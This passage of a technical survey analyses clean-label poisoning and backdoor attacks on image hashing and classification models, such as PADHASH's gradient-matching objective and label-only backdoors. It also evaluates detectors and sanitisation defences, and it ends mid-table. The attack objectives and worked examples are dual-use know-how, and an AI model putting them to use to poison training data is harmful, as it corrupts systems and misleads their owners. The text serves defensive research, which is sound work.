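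Older clean-label methods moved the poisoned images close to the chosen image in feature space. This approach works if the victim keeps most of a trained network fixed, but not if training also changes the features. In a 2020 test on CIFAR-10 with a network trained from scratch, Poison Frogs, one of these older methods, succeeded in 1.25 percent of cases, while gradient matching succeeded in 90 percent.

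For hashing, the method needs a loss that the attacker can calculate for one image at a time. CSQ and DPN have such a loss because they compare each image with a preset code. HashNet and DCH use losses defined on pairs of images, so an attacker would first have to decide which other images to pair each image with.

### Why direction alone can fall short

Li and colleagues add a second part to the objective, which compares the gradients themselves as well as their directions. PADHASH minimises

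(1 − α) (1 − cos(G_v, G_p)) + α |G_v − G_p| / (|G_v| |G_p|).

The weight α sets how much closeness counts. With α = 0, the objective is the one from Witches' Brew.

A model with only two weights shows why closeness can matter. Suppose G_v = (3, 4), the step size is 0.1, and the clean images in the same training step contribute a gradient of (−1, −1), which works against the attacker. The table compares two sets of poisoned images with the mislabelled photograph they are meant to imitate.

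| Added to the clean images | Gradient | Direction part | Closeness part | Objective at α = 0.3 | Change in false-label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | | | +0.70 |
| Poison A | (0.3, 0.4) | 0 | 1.80 | 0.54 | +0.45 |
| Poison B | (3, 3) | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.02 | −1.40 |
| Mislabelled photograph | (3, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.80 |

Poison A's gradient has exactly the right direction but is so small that the clean images outweigh it, and the loss still rises. Poison B's gradient is slightly misaligned, but the poison works almost as well as the false label. Using PADHASH's objective would therefore select B, even though A is the better match on direction alone.

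The closeness part mainly penalises weak gradients. For two gradients that point the same way, it equals the difference between 1/|G_p| and 1/|G_v|. In the example, the penalty would be 1.8 for a gradient ten times too short and only 0.18 for one ten times too long. This suits the attacker, but it also makes α hard to interpret. If both gradients shrink to a tenth of their length, the closeness part becomes ten times as large and the direction part stays the same, so the same α can balance the two parts quite differently in two models.

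In their 2020 experiments, Geiping and colleagues matched the direction of the gradients because gradient lengths vary greatly during training. When they minimised the distance between the gradients instead, the attack's success rate fell from 91 to 61 percent. Minimising distance worked better only in very narrow networks.

In Li and colleagues' tests, the benefit of raising α depended on the hashing method. Against CSQ on ImageNet100, the success rate rose from 24 percent at α = 0 to 76 percent at α = 0.4, the highest value tested. Against DPN on CIFAR10, it rose only from 80.0 to 81.4 percent at α = 0.05, then fell to 57.2 percent at α = 0.4. For their main CIFAR10 experiments, they used the α values that did best in this test. A real attacker could not measure success on the victim in advance, and a poor choice of α could lower the success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

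### The main results

In the main experiments, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and trains the surrogate on 10 or 20 percent of the victim's data. The table gives success rates in percent at the usual 30 percent threshold. The poison rate is 0.05 percent on ImageNet100 and a stated 0.25 percent on CIFAR10.

| Dataset and hashing method | Surrogate data | No attack | Witches' Brew | PADHASH |
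|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet100, CSQ | 10% | 0.6 | 52.2 | 78.2 |
| ImageNet100, CSQ | 20% | 0.6 | 20.0 | 66.3 |
| ImageNet100, DPN | 10% | 1.6 | 79.5 | 82.6 |
| ImageNet100, DPN | 20% | 1.6 | 77.5 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR10, CSQ | 10% | 1.9 | 32.2 | 38.6 |
| CIFAR10, CSQ | 20% | 1.9 | 42.4 | 61.3 |
| CIFAR10, DPN | 10% | 1.6 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR10, DPN | 20% | 1.6 | 77.4 | 78.4 |

PADHASH outperformed Witches' Brew in every row, by 0.5 to 46.3 points. Against DPN on CIFAR10, the lead is smaller than the printed margins of error, so there is no clear evidence that the closeness part helps there.

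The results for CSQ on ImageNet100 are odd. More data should help the surrogate imitate the victim, and PADHASH did improve in the other three cases. But here, doubling the data lowered its success rate from 78.2 to 66.3 percent and that of Witches' Brew from 52.2 to 20.0 percent. Li and colleagues do not explain the drop, which is much larger than the reported margins of 2 to 4 points. The attack may depend heavily on the particular surrogate, in which case the 78.2 percent could be partly due to a lucky training run. Geiping and colleagues also warn that results in targeted poisoning vary a lot with the chosen image and the pair of classes.

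PADHASH also worked on MS-COCO, where images have several labels. At a poison rate of 0.1 percent, its best results were 82.7 percent against CSQ and 66.7 percent against DPN, compared with 57.3 and 56.0 percent for Witches' Brew.

The attack barely affected ordinary searches. The four poisoned models that Li and colleagues checked had MAPs within 0.6 points of the clean models', and three scored slightly higher. But a MAP averaged over 1,000 or 2,000 test images is a poor measure of how searches perform for photographs that closely resemble the chosen one.

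Near copies of the chosen photograph also set off the attack. On CIFAR10, Li and colleagues added noise to the query or compressed it as a JPEG, and the success rate was between 65 and 81 percent, compared with 69 to 76 percent for the original. They conclude that the attack can resist preprocessing by the owner, but they altered only the query, which contained no perturbation for noise or compression to destroy. The test shows that the photograph still works after people have saved and shared it, but they did not test what happens if the owner compresses the training images.

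### When the attacker knows less about the victim

An outside attacker may not be able to collect a tenth of the victim's data. Li and colleagues therefore trained a surrogate on STL10, a separate photograph dataset, and attacked models trained on CIFAR10. PADHASH succeeded in 46.9 percent of cases against CSQ and 28.7 percent against DPN, so DPN's apparent vulnerability in the main results depended largely on the attacker having the victim's own images.

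To test the attack on unknown architectures, they prepared the poison on an ensemble of four networks. The table shows the success rates (%) against six victim models, four of which use a network from the ensemble.

| Victim network | In the ensemble | CSQ | DPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | yes | 88.0 | 85.3 |
| ResNet18 | yes | 74.6 | 75.3 |
| ResNet50 | yes | 68.6 | 62.0 |
| VGG16 | yes | 22.0 | 22.0 |
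| ResNet34 | no | 36.0 | 35.3 |
| VGG11 | no | 20.0 | 16.0 |

Only the results for ResNet34 and VGG11 measure how well the attack works on networks outside the attacker's ensemble. The attack succeeded about half as often against ResNet34 as against ResNet18 and ResNet50, even though the ensemble contained both of those networks, which have similar architectures to ResNet34. The rates are still far above the 1 or 2 percent measured without an attack.

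VGG16 resisted the attack despite being in the ensemble. It has 16 layers, fewer than any of the ResNets, so Li and colleagues can't be right to suggest that it resisted because it is deeper than the other victims. Geiping and colleagues had similar trouble with the VGG family in 2020. Their poison from a ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded in 45 percent of cases against ResNet-18 and 8 percent against VGG11. Adding VGG11 to a mixed ensemble raised the success rate against it to 35 percent, but including VGG16 helped much less in the hashing experiment.

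Success rates changed little further when the attacker also did not know the victim's hashing method. With a CSQ ensemble and DPN victims, PADHASH succeeded in 48.0 percent of cases against ResNet34 and 20.6 percent against VGG11. With a DPN ensemble and CSQ victims, the figures were 35.3 and 16.6 percent.

### Why the comparison with BadHash is uneven

Li and colleagues' comparison of the two attacks would be unfair even with equal poison rates and no dispute over BadHash's labels. On ImageNet100, PADHASH uses all 65 poisoned images to change the hash code of one photograph, while BadHash must use the same number to teach the model a trigger that works on every photograph.

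In Geiping and colleagues' 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, targeted poisoning quickly got harder as the number of chosen images grew. The table gives their results.

| Chosen images | Poison rate | Poison rate per chosen image | Success rate per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 4 | 1% | 0.25% | 36% |
| 4 | 4% | 1% | 65% |
| 16 | 4% | 0.25% | 18% |

Targeting four images with four times as much poison worked less well than targeting one image, so the sets of poison seem to interfere with one another.

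If PADHASH needs 65 poisoned images for every chosen photograph, ten photographs would require 650, or 0.5 percent of ImageNet100's training set. At that poisoning rate, BadHash reached 82.6 percent against CSQ with a trigger meant for any photograph. The target class has 1,300 training images, so PADHASH could cover at most 20 photographs, even if the attacker poisoned the whole class. Li and colleagues do not report how success changes with the number of photographs, so the number at which BadHash would need fewer poisoned images is unknown.

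### The clean-image backdoor

Chen and colleagues' attack also works with unaltered queries, but it changes only the labels in the training set. Their hypothetical attacker is a dishonest labelling company that can write annotations but cannot edit pictures. The attack targets classifiers that give each picture several labels, and its trigger is a combination of categories, such as a person, a car and a traffic light.

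In one version, the attacker removes the label "traffic light" from every training picture that contains all three. The trained classifier then tends to miss traffic lights in such scenes. On MS-COCO, at a poison rate of 1.5 percent, the two networks that Chen and colleagues tested missed the light in 89 and 96 percent of the test pictures that clean models had labelled correctly.

This is a backdoor in the strict sense, because it affects any picture with the right combination. But the attacker cannot simply add the trigger to a chosen photograph, because the picture has to contain it naturally, as *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes.

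Inspecting the labels could also expose the attack, since every poisoned label disagrees with its picture. Chen and colleagues argue that these errors are hard to distinguish from ordinary labelling mistakes. That is plausible for a single picture, but someone relabelling a few dozen street scenes would notice that the traffic light was missing every time.

A program may miss a wrong label that a person would notice, such as "cat" on a picture of a horse. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger attack that relabels pictures with a shared natural feature, such as a background colour. It averaged 92.1 percent success at a poison rate of 0.5 percent, although the attacker must also alter the queries. Xu and colleagues checked the poisoned labels with CleanLab, a program based on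 confident learning. It failed to separate them from correct ones because the network had learned the false association and was highly confident in it. This supports the earlier inference that a program trained on dirty-label poison can end up approving it.

Li and colleagues adapted the clean-image backdoor to hashing in two ways. One of these, adding a false label, had no effect, which they attribute to the pictures containing no features of the added class. CSQ's use of voting to set hash centres may also contribute, because a fourth label added to a picture with three can tie the vote on a bit but never overturn it.

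Replacing one label with another worked better, but success did not rise steadily with the poison rate. Against CSQ on MS-COCO, it rose from 5.8 percent at a poison rate of 0.1 percent to 44.4 percent at 1 percent, then fell to 0.6 percent at 2 percent. When the threshold was lowered from 30 to 10 percent of the results, success at the 2 percent poison rate was 76.2 percent. About three quarters of the queries therefore returned enough images of the target class to pass the lower threshold but not the usual one. According to Li and colleagues, the heavier poisoning brought the codes of the two classes close together, so the results mixed both.

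## Finding poisoned images in the training set

Checking labels can't reveal clean-label poison, so most detectors examine how a neural network represents the images. They run every training image through a network, record the outputs of an internal layer, and search each class for images whose outputs differ systematically from the rest.

The best of the newest detectors finds almost all clean-label poison in tests on image classifiers, as long as the owner has some trusted clean images. Its value for hashing is much less certain, because the papers that introduced the detectors discussed here report no results for poisoned hashing models, and Hu and colleagues did not try any detector on BadHash.

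Two rates describe a detector's performance. The detection rate is the share of poisoned images it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean images it flags by mistake.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

The highest detection rates come from semantic counterfactual residualization, which Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, designed to separate the effect of poison from the ordinary variety within a class. The owner trains a classifier on the suspect data and collects 30 trusted images of each class. For every training image, SCR takes the classifier's features h, a list of numbers, and looks for the mixture of trusted features from the same class that comes closest to it:

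minimise |h − Σ αⱼhⱼ|², where the weights αⱼ are never negative and add up to 1.

The full formula also has a small penalty that discourages relying on a few trusted images. The residual, r = h − Σ αⱼhⱼ, is the part of h that ordinary variation among the trusted images does not explain.

Suppose two trusted truck images have the features (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), and two poisoned ones have (3, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 2). The closest mixtures of the trusted features are (3, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), so both residuals are (0, 0, 2). Subtracting the class average, (2, 2, 0), instead would leave (1, −1, 2) and (−1, 1, 2), which mix the shared part with differences between the trucks.

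For each class, SCR next estimates a shift that a group of residuals shares. It continues only with classes whose shift is unusually large compared with the other classes. It then scores each image in those classes by how far its residual extends in the direction of the shift, and flags the image if the score is implausibly high given the trusted images.

The table shows detection rates in percent for the clean-label attacks in Yang and colleagues' experiments. LC is Turner and colleagues' attack, BAAT uses a visual attribute of the image as its trigger, and COMBAT trains a trigger generator together with a surrogate model. PSBD, FLARE and AGPD date from 2025 and SAM-Beatrix from 2026.

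| Attack and dataset | Within-class poison rate | SCR | SAM-Beatrix | PSBD | FLARE | AGPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100.0 | 75.0 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| SIG, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.6 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| COMBAT, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 100.0 | 95.6 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| BAAT, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 100.0 | 90.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BAAT, CIFAR-100 | 10% | 100.0 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
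| BAAT, Tiny ImageNet | 50% | 100.0 | 90.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 96.8 |

PSBD, FLARE and AGPD each missed at least 85 percent of the poisoned images in four or five of the six tests. PSBD measures how a network's predictions shift when some of its units are randomly switched off, FLARE combines features from several layers, and AGPD uses gradients. SAM-Beatrix was much more consistent, but it flagged about 5 percent of the clean images in every test. A detector's average over many attacks can therefore be a poor guide to how well it detects a particular clean-label attack.

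SCR's false alarm rate over the whole training set was between 0.1 and 2.4 percent in these tests, but the false alarms fall only on classes that SCR has singled out. In the BAAT test on CIFAR-10, it singled out only the target class, so a rate of 2.4 percent means the owner would lose about 1,200 of that class's 4,500 clean images, or more than a quarter. In retraining tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy for the target class, averaged over all attacks, was 93.0 percent after SCR and 95.3 percent after removing exactly the poisoned images.

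Yang and colleagues left LC, SIG and COMBAT out of the tests on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet because those attacks did not work well enough there, so the evidence on datasets with many classes comes from BAAT alone. SCR assumes that the attacker has one target class. If many classes were poisoned, a large shift would no longer be unusual, and the screening step could miss all of them. Without screening, the average false alarm rate rose to between 47 and 63 percent, so the step cannot be dropped.

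### Clusters within a class

Activation clustering is an older method that needs no trusted images. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train a network on the suspect data and record the outputs of its last hidden layer for every image. They reduce each image's outputs to a few numbers, then split each class into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each image to the nearer of two centres.

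The method assumes that a backdoored network uses different features to put genuine and poisoned images in the same class. In a 2018 experiment with traffic signs, the network classified genuine speed-limit signs by their own features and mislabelled stop signs by stop-sign features plus the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images would also show speed-limit signs, so this contrast is weaker.

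K-means produces two clusters even in a clean class, so the owner needs a further test to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three tests, but clean-label poison can undermine all of them.

| Test | Sign of poison | Problem with clean-label poison |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without one cluster, then classify its images | The new network gives most of them a different label | The images are genuine trucks, so the network may well call them trucks |
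| Compare the sizes of the clusters | One cluster is much smaller than the other | If poison makes up 60 percent of the class, the smaller cluster is the clean one |
| Measure how distinct the clusters are | The clusters are clearly separate | Poison that resembles the rest of its class forms no separate cluster |

CIBA should be particularly hard to detect with the retraining test, because its patch has some effect even on a network trained without the poisoned cluster.

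The experiments in the 2018 paper all use false labels. Later tests on clean-label attacks, which also cover spectral signatures, had mixed results.

### The spectral test and where it reverses

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also start from a network trained on the suspect data. For each class, they average the images' features and subtract the average from every image. They then find the direction v in which the centred features vary most, and calculate an outlier score for each image x:

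score(x) = [(R(x) − average) · v]²,

where R(x) is the image's list of features. The owner removes the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrains the network.

A simplified case shows when the method works. Suppose that all the clean images of a class have the same features, that all the poisoned images share features a distance D away, and that the poisoned images make up a share p of the class. The average then lies pD from the clean images and (1 − p)D from the poisoned ones, and v runs along the line joining the two groups. A clean image scores (pD)² and a poisoned one ((1 − p)D)², so the poisoned images score higher when p is less than half.

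| Share of the class that is poisoned | Score of a clean image, in units of D² | Score of a poisoned image, in units of D² |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |
| 24% | 0.0576 | 0.5776 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

When 5 percent of a class is poisoned, the poisoned images clearly have the higher scores, but above 50 percent the clean images do. In CIBA's ImageNet experiment, 60 of the class's 100 images are poisoned. An owner who expected 10 poisoned images would remove the 15 with the highest scores, all of them clean, and raise the within-class poison rate from 60 to 71 percent. An owner who correctly expected 60 would remove 90 images, including all 40 clean ones, and leave only 10, all poisoned.

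The calculation ignores the spread within each group, and that spread weakens the method even when there is little poison. Suppose that both groups' features are normally distributed along the line between them with standard deviation s, that D is 2s, and that 5 percent of the class is poisoned. Removing the images with the top 7.5 percent of scores along that line would catch slightly less than half of the poisoned images.

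The method might also examine the wrong direction. Poison adds p(1 − p)D² to the variance along the line between the groups, and in this example that adds only 0.19s². If the clean images' variance is 20 percent higher in some other direction, perhaps because some trucks are photographed from the side and others from the front, v will point in that direction instead.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if p is below one half and D² is at least 6σ²/p, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. For this guarantee to hold, smaller amounts of poison must lie further from the clean images. D has to be about 11σ at a within-class poison rate of 5 percent and about 17σ at 2 percent. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed with less separation.

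In the 2018 experiments on CIFAR-10, which used mislabelled poison, the method usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. It did much worse when *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on a clean-label attack. The test specified which class was poisoned and let the method flag 135 images, although only 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of classes, it found none of the poisoned images, which is worse than chance, since a random selection of 135 would have contained at least 15. In the best case, it found almost half.

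The likely reason, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), is that clean-label attacks can place poisoned images on or near the genuine images in feature space. The survey's conclusion that this defeats ordinary spectral filters is too strong as a general rule, because Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *ASSET* that spectral signatures caught most of the poison from some clean-label attacks and none from others.

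The table gives their detection rates on CIFAR-10, with false alarm rates in brackets, both in percent. Sleeper Agent and Narcissus are clean-label attacks that optimise the changes to the poisoned images. The last column shows Pan and colleagues' own detector.

| Attack and method of training | Poison rate | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC, from scratch | 1% | 91.2 (0.4) | 80.2 (0.7) | 96.2 (0.8) |
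| Sleeper Agent, from scratch | 1% | 75.6 (21.5) | 87.6 (0.6) | 96.6 (0.4) |
| Narcissus, from scratch | 0.05% | 0.0 (34.3) | 0.0 (0.1) | 92.0 (0.3) |
| Sleeper Agent, all layers fine-tuned | 5% | 57.2 (32.5) | 39.2 (5.8) | 95.2 (0.5) |
| Hidden trigger, last layer fine-tuned | 5% | 41.6 (34.4) | 53.6 (5.1) | 95.6 (0.3) |

The last two rows matter most for hashing, because hashing models usually start from a pre-trained network. Both older methods did considerably worse on Sleeper Agent in this setting, even though the poison rate was higher. Pan and colleagues explain that a pre-trained network already has good features for ordinary images, so further training does less to separate poisoned images from ordinary ones.

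### Pushing clean and poisoned images apart

ASSET trains a separate network to produce a difference between clean and poisoned images, rather than relying on one that appears in an ordinary network. The training uses a set of trusted images, which need no labels. Pan and colleagues used 1,000.

Training alternates between lowering a loss on the trusted images and raising a loss on the suspect training set. Clean training images resemble the trusted ones, so the two effects roughly cancel out for them. Nothing offsets the increase for the poisoned images, so they should end up with a high loss.

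For unlabelled data, both steps use the variance of the network's k outputs:

L(x) = (1/k) Σ (fᵢ(x) − f̄(x))²,

where f̄(x) is the average output for image x. Outputs of (1, 1, 1, 1) have a loss of 0, while (4, 0, 0, 0) has a loss of 3. If the training set has labels, the second step uses an ordinary classification loss instead, because it works faster.

When very few images are poisoned, the second step would mostly affect clean images. ASSET therefore first selects the most suspicious images in each small batch and raises the loss only on those. It selects them with a small network trained to distinguish the trusted images from the suspect ones, using features from a model trained on the poisoned data.

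After training, ASSET sets aside the half of the training set with the highest losses, fits a normal curve to the rest, and flags every image whose loss is very unlikely under that curve. This assumes that at most half of the whole training set is poisoned. CIBA stays well below that limit, even though it poisons most of its target class. The limit is much stricter for spectral signatures because they examine one class at a time.

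Pan and colleagues support the approach with Le Cam's bound, a result from statistics. The total variation distance T between the distributions of clean and poisoned images measures how little they overlap, and the best possible detector has an error of ½(1 − T). Images altered by an attacker do not occur naturally, so T should be 1 and the error 0. This shows that a perfect detector exists in principle, but not that ASSET finds it or that 1,000 trusted images are enough.

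The Narcissus result is the best evidence that ASSET improves on older detectors. The attack poisoned only 25 of the 50,000 training images. Six of the seven older detectors in the comparison found none of them, and the seventh found 3. ASSET found 23 but also wrongly flagged about 170 clean images. Removing all the flagged images lowered the attack's success rate from 99.7 to 9.7 percent. Yang and colleagues included neither ASSET nor Narcissus in their 2026 experiments, so it is unclear whether ASSET or SCR is the better detector, or whether SCR would catch this attack.

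### Checking an image's neighbours

Deep k-NN filtering removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours in feature space. Peri, Gupta and colleagues designed it for targeted poisoning, which works without a trigger (*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2019).

The tested attacks place poisoned images close to the attacker's chosen image in feature space. If the attacker wants a photograph of an aeroplane to count as a frog, the poisoned frog images lie among the aeroplane images, so they can be detected by comparing their labels with their neighbours' labels. The network that computes the features was trained only on clean images, so it has not learned to place the poisoned frog images with the other frog images.

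On CIFAR-10, the filter stopped two attacks, feature collision and convex polytope. It removed 799 of the 800 poisoned images from feature collision, along with 0.6 percent of the clean images. Convex polytope is a stronger attack that surrounds the chosen image with poison, and the filter removed all 510 of its poisoned images and 4.3 percent of the clean ones.

The choice of k matters because poisoned images can be near neighbours of one another, and their shared label then counts towards keeping them. Suppose 60 poisoned trucks form a tight group among 100 birds. With k = 100, a poisoned truck's neighbours include about 60 trucks and 40 birds, so the filter keeps it. With k = 150, they include about 60 trucks and 90 birds, so the filter removes it. Peri and colleagues recommend a k between one and two times the size of the largest class, which would be 100 to 200 here. If the target class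 is much smaller than the others, they copy its images until the classes are equal in size.

The filter fails when the poison does not lie near another class. Peri and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and it may apply to PADHASH, which matches gradients and does not need to place a poisoned image near the chosen photograph. However, an image that fits its class perfectly would produce almost no gradient under CSQ or DPN. PADHASH's poisoned trucks therefore probably lie some distance from the middle of their class in the attacker's surrogate model, but perhaps not far enough for another class to win the vote.

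BadHash's poisoned images look easier to catch than CIBA's because they all move towards one confusing class. A truck poisoned with CIBA could have neighbours from many classes, but the filter would still remove it if any other class outnumbered trucks among those neighbours. Both predictions assume that the owner's clean model resembles the attacker's surrogate.

### Where the trusted images come from

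SCR, ASSET, Deep k-NN and the newer *SAGE* (2026) all depend on clean data. *SAGE* cleans a training set by comparing it with verified examples. An owner whose images all come from an untrusted source has to find some clean ones before using any of these methods.

Choosing images at random is risky. If 5 percent of a class is poisoned, 30 random images have only about a one in five chance of all being clean. In CIBA's ImageNet experiment, where the class has 40 clean images left, 30 random images would include 18 poisoned ones on average.

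A detector that relies on trusted images can fail if just one of them is poisoned. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested a detector that uses 100 trusted images to help it search for unusual high-frequency patterns. It caught 99.95 percent of the BadNets poison when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11 percent when one was poisoned. Other detectors may be less sensitive, but Zeng and colleagues found serious losses in all five defences they tested.

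When the poison altered only the images and left the labels correct, people selecting clean images by eye did little better than chance. Automatic methods were also unreliable. In a test with the Narcissus attack, the images that a spectral filter rated least suspicious were 94 percent clean, compared with an expected 90 percent for a random selection. Another method, which chose images close to a reconstructed centre of each class, selected only poisoned ones.

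Meta-Sift looks for a small clean subset instead of every poisoned image. It assumes a network trained only on clean images will have a high loss on poisoned ones, so it searches for the split of the dataset where training on one part gives the highest loss on the other. Trying every split would take too long, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight for how much it belongs to each part and adjusts the weights gradually during training. It repeats the process with randomly altered copies of the images, combines the weights, and selects the images most likely to be clean.

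Zeng and colleagues report that every selected image was clean across a wide range of attacks, and that existing defences worked about as well with these images as with randomly chosen clean ones. Selecting clean images is easier than finding every poisoned one because the selection can be small and leave out thousands of clean images.

The assumption could fail if a clean network still recognises the poisoned images, because their loss would then be low. CIBA's patch might leave images recognisable in this way. The method may also work poorly when most of a class is poisoned. If 60 truck images contain a trigger and 40 do not, a network trained on the 60 could have a high loss on the 40, and a search for the highest loss might mark the clean ones as poisoned. Both concerns are inferences from the method's objective.

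### Adapting the detectors to hashing

To use these detectors on a hashing model, an owner would first have to choose a layer to inspect. The hash codes are a poor choice because training makes the codes of images in the same class similar, and the sign function discards most of the remaining differences.

The layer just before the hash layer should be more useful. Chen and colleagues found that the last hidden layer was sufficient for activation clustering, and Tran and colleagues removed the most poison on average when they used the second-to-last block of their network. These results may not hold for hashing, where the loss arranges images by similarity instead of sorting them into classes. An owner could compare layers by planting known poison in a copy of the training set and measuring how much of it they can find using each layer.

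Images with several labels cause a different problem, because all these detectors except ASSET in its unlabelled form need to know which images belong to the same class. An owner could group every photograph that contains a person, but street scenes and ski slopes differ so much that the natural variation could hide the poison. Tran and colleagues tested a mild version of this in 2018 by merging cats and dogs into one "pets" class. Spectral signatures still found all the mislabelled cars, but cars differ from pets much more than a subtly altered pet would.

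Grouping photographs by their exact combination of labels would make the groups more uniform but much smaller. Pascal VOC's 20 categories form 190 possible pairs, so SCR would need 5,700 trusted images to have 30 for each pair, which is more than half of that dataset. Small classes cause the same problem even when each image has a single label, as with the 100-image classes in Gao and colleagues' ImageNet set.

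ASSET may be the easiest to adapt because its trusted images need no labels and its variance loss can also work without them. In 2023, Pan and colleagues also tested it on networks that learn from unlabelled images by pulling together the features of related pictures, somewhat as pairwise hashing does. ASSET's average detection rate was 95.0 percent, compared with 25.7 percent for the best older method. In one attack on such a network, varying the number of outputs from 5 to 1,000 made little difference, and ASSET detected between 92.6 and 97.4 percent of the poison. A hashing model's 16 to 64 outputs fall within that range.

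The most important choice is probably whether to inspect the images with a model that was trained on the poisoned data. Poisoned images from CIBA or BadHash may lie far from their class under a clean model but close to it under a model that has learned the backdoor. Comparing each image with its neighbours may therefore work only with a clean model.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering were designed for poisoned models and rely on the model having learned a strong response to the trigger. That response might still be visible before the hash layer, even if the poisoned images' codes have merged with the rest of the class. A clean model would lack this response, and scattered poisoned images might not form a single cluster or share one direction in feature space.

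An owner without enough trusted images to train a clean hashing model could inspect the suspect images with the public network from which training started. If its source is trustworthy, the original copy of that network cannot contain the attacker's backdoor, because it has not been trained on the suspect data. But its features would be less suited to the owner's classes, and CIBA's perturbations might affect those features less than they affect the codes of the surrogate model the attacker used to calculate them.

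Comparing the starting network with the trained model could reveal more than examining either one alone. Poisoned images with a trigger should move unusually far during training, from a position far from their class to one close to its centre. Rare but genuine images would also move, since the model learns to recognise an odd-looking truck as a truck. A defender would therefore need to check whether the images that moved furthest share a feature, similar to the check SCR makes with its residuals.

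## Cleaning the images and training so that poison has less effect

An owner who cannot tell which images are poisoned can alter all of them, or change how the model trains, so that the poison has less effect. Both approaches avoid the detection step, which often fails. In *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024), the Deep k-NN filter removed only 31 of the 500 Witches' Brew poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 training set, along with 464 clean images. Cleaning also changes the clean images, which usually makes the model less accurate.

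The test results for the methods below come from image classifiers, so the methods' effect on hashing can only be inferred. Gao and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues did not try any of these methods on a hashing model's training data, although Li and colleagues suggest augmentation and training on subsets as defences against PADHASH. Gao and colleagues did test a different change to training on a poisoned hashing model: differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one image.

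### Mixing images and adding noise

Data augmentation trains the network on altered copies of the images. The mixup method blends two training images and their labels in the same proportion:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂.

Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. With a mixing weight of λ = 0.7, a truck blended with a bird is labeled 70 percent truck and 30 percent bird. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label by area. Blending weakens a faint perturbation. Both methods also sometimes put part of a trigger on an image with a different label, which makes the trigger a less reliable sign of the target class.

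Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues found that strong data augmentation made poisoning much less effective, including poisoning adapted to the defence (*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, 2020). In their backdoor test, CutMix also raised validation accuracy by 9 percent. *DP-InstaHide* (2021) combines augmentation with a differential-privacy guarantee.

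Augmentation would need adjusting for hashing. The HashNet loss treats two images as either similar or dissimilar, but a blend of a truck and a bird is partly similar to both classes. CSQ is easier to adapt, because training could compute a blended image's loss against both hash centres and weight the two losses by λ.

FrieNDs, a method from 2022, adds noise to every training image. Random noise strong enough to mask a perturbation would also damage the features that the network needs, so the owner calculates a "friendly" noise pattern for the images, designed to reduce the model's accuracy as little as possible. The model then trains on the images with this pattern and some weak random noise added.

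### Dropping isolated images during training

EPIC, the method in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), periodically compares the gradients of images in the same class during training. Most images have neighbours with similar gradients, but an effective poisoned image tends to be isolated because it changes the weights in an unusual way. EPIC drops the isolated images and continues training on the rest. Nobody has to identify which of the dropped images were poisoned, but EPIC also drops unusual clean images.

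### Redrawing the images with a generative model

A generative model trained on photographs can redraw each training image to remove small unnatural details while keeping its content. PureGen, from 2024, repeatedly makes small random changes to the suspect image that bring it closer to the model's learned pattern of natural images. One version uses an energy-based model, which gives natural images a low energy score, and the other uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. Both are slow because they need hundreds of steps per image.

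*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster successor that needs only one pass. An encoder turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8 × 8 grid of vectors, the program replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 learned ones, and a decoder rebuilds the image. If the vectors were single numbers and the nearest learned values were 0.2 and 0.6, a clean value of 0.25 and a poisoned value of 0.30 would both become 0.2. A small perturbation would change the result only if it pushed a value past the midpoint, 0.4.

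Branch and colleagues compared these methods on CIFAR-10. The table shows attack success in percent, with accuracy on ordinary images in brackets. Gradient matching is the method behind Witches' Brew, and Bullseye Polytope surrounds a chosen image with poison in feature space.

| Defence | Gradient matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 (94.8) | 44.0 (94.9) | 46.0 (89.8) |
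| EPIC | 10.0 (85.1) | 27.3 (82.2) | 42.0 (82.0) |
| FrieNDs | 0.0 (91.2) | 8.3 (91.0) | 8.0 (87.8) |
| JPEG compression | 0.0 (90.0) | 1.8 (92.9) | 0.0 (90.4) |
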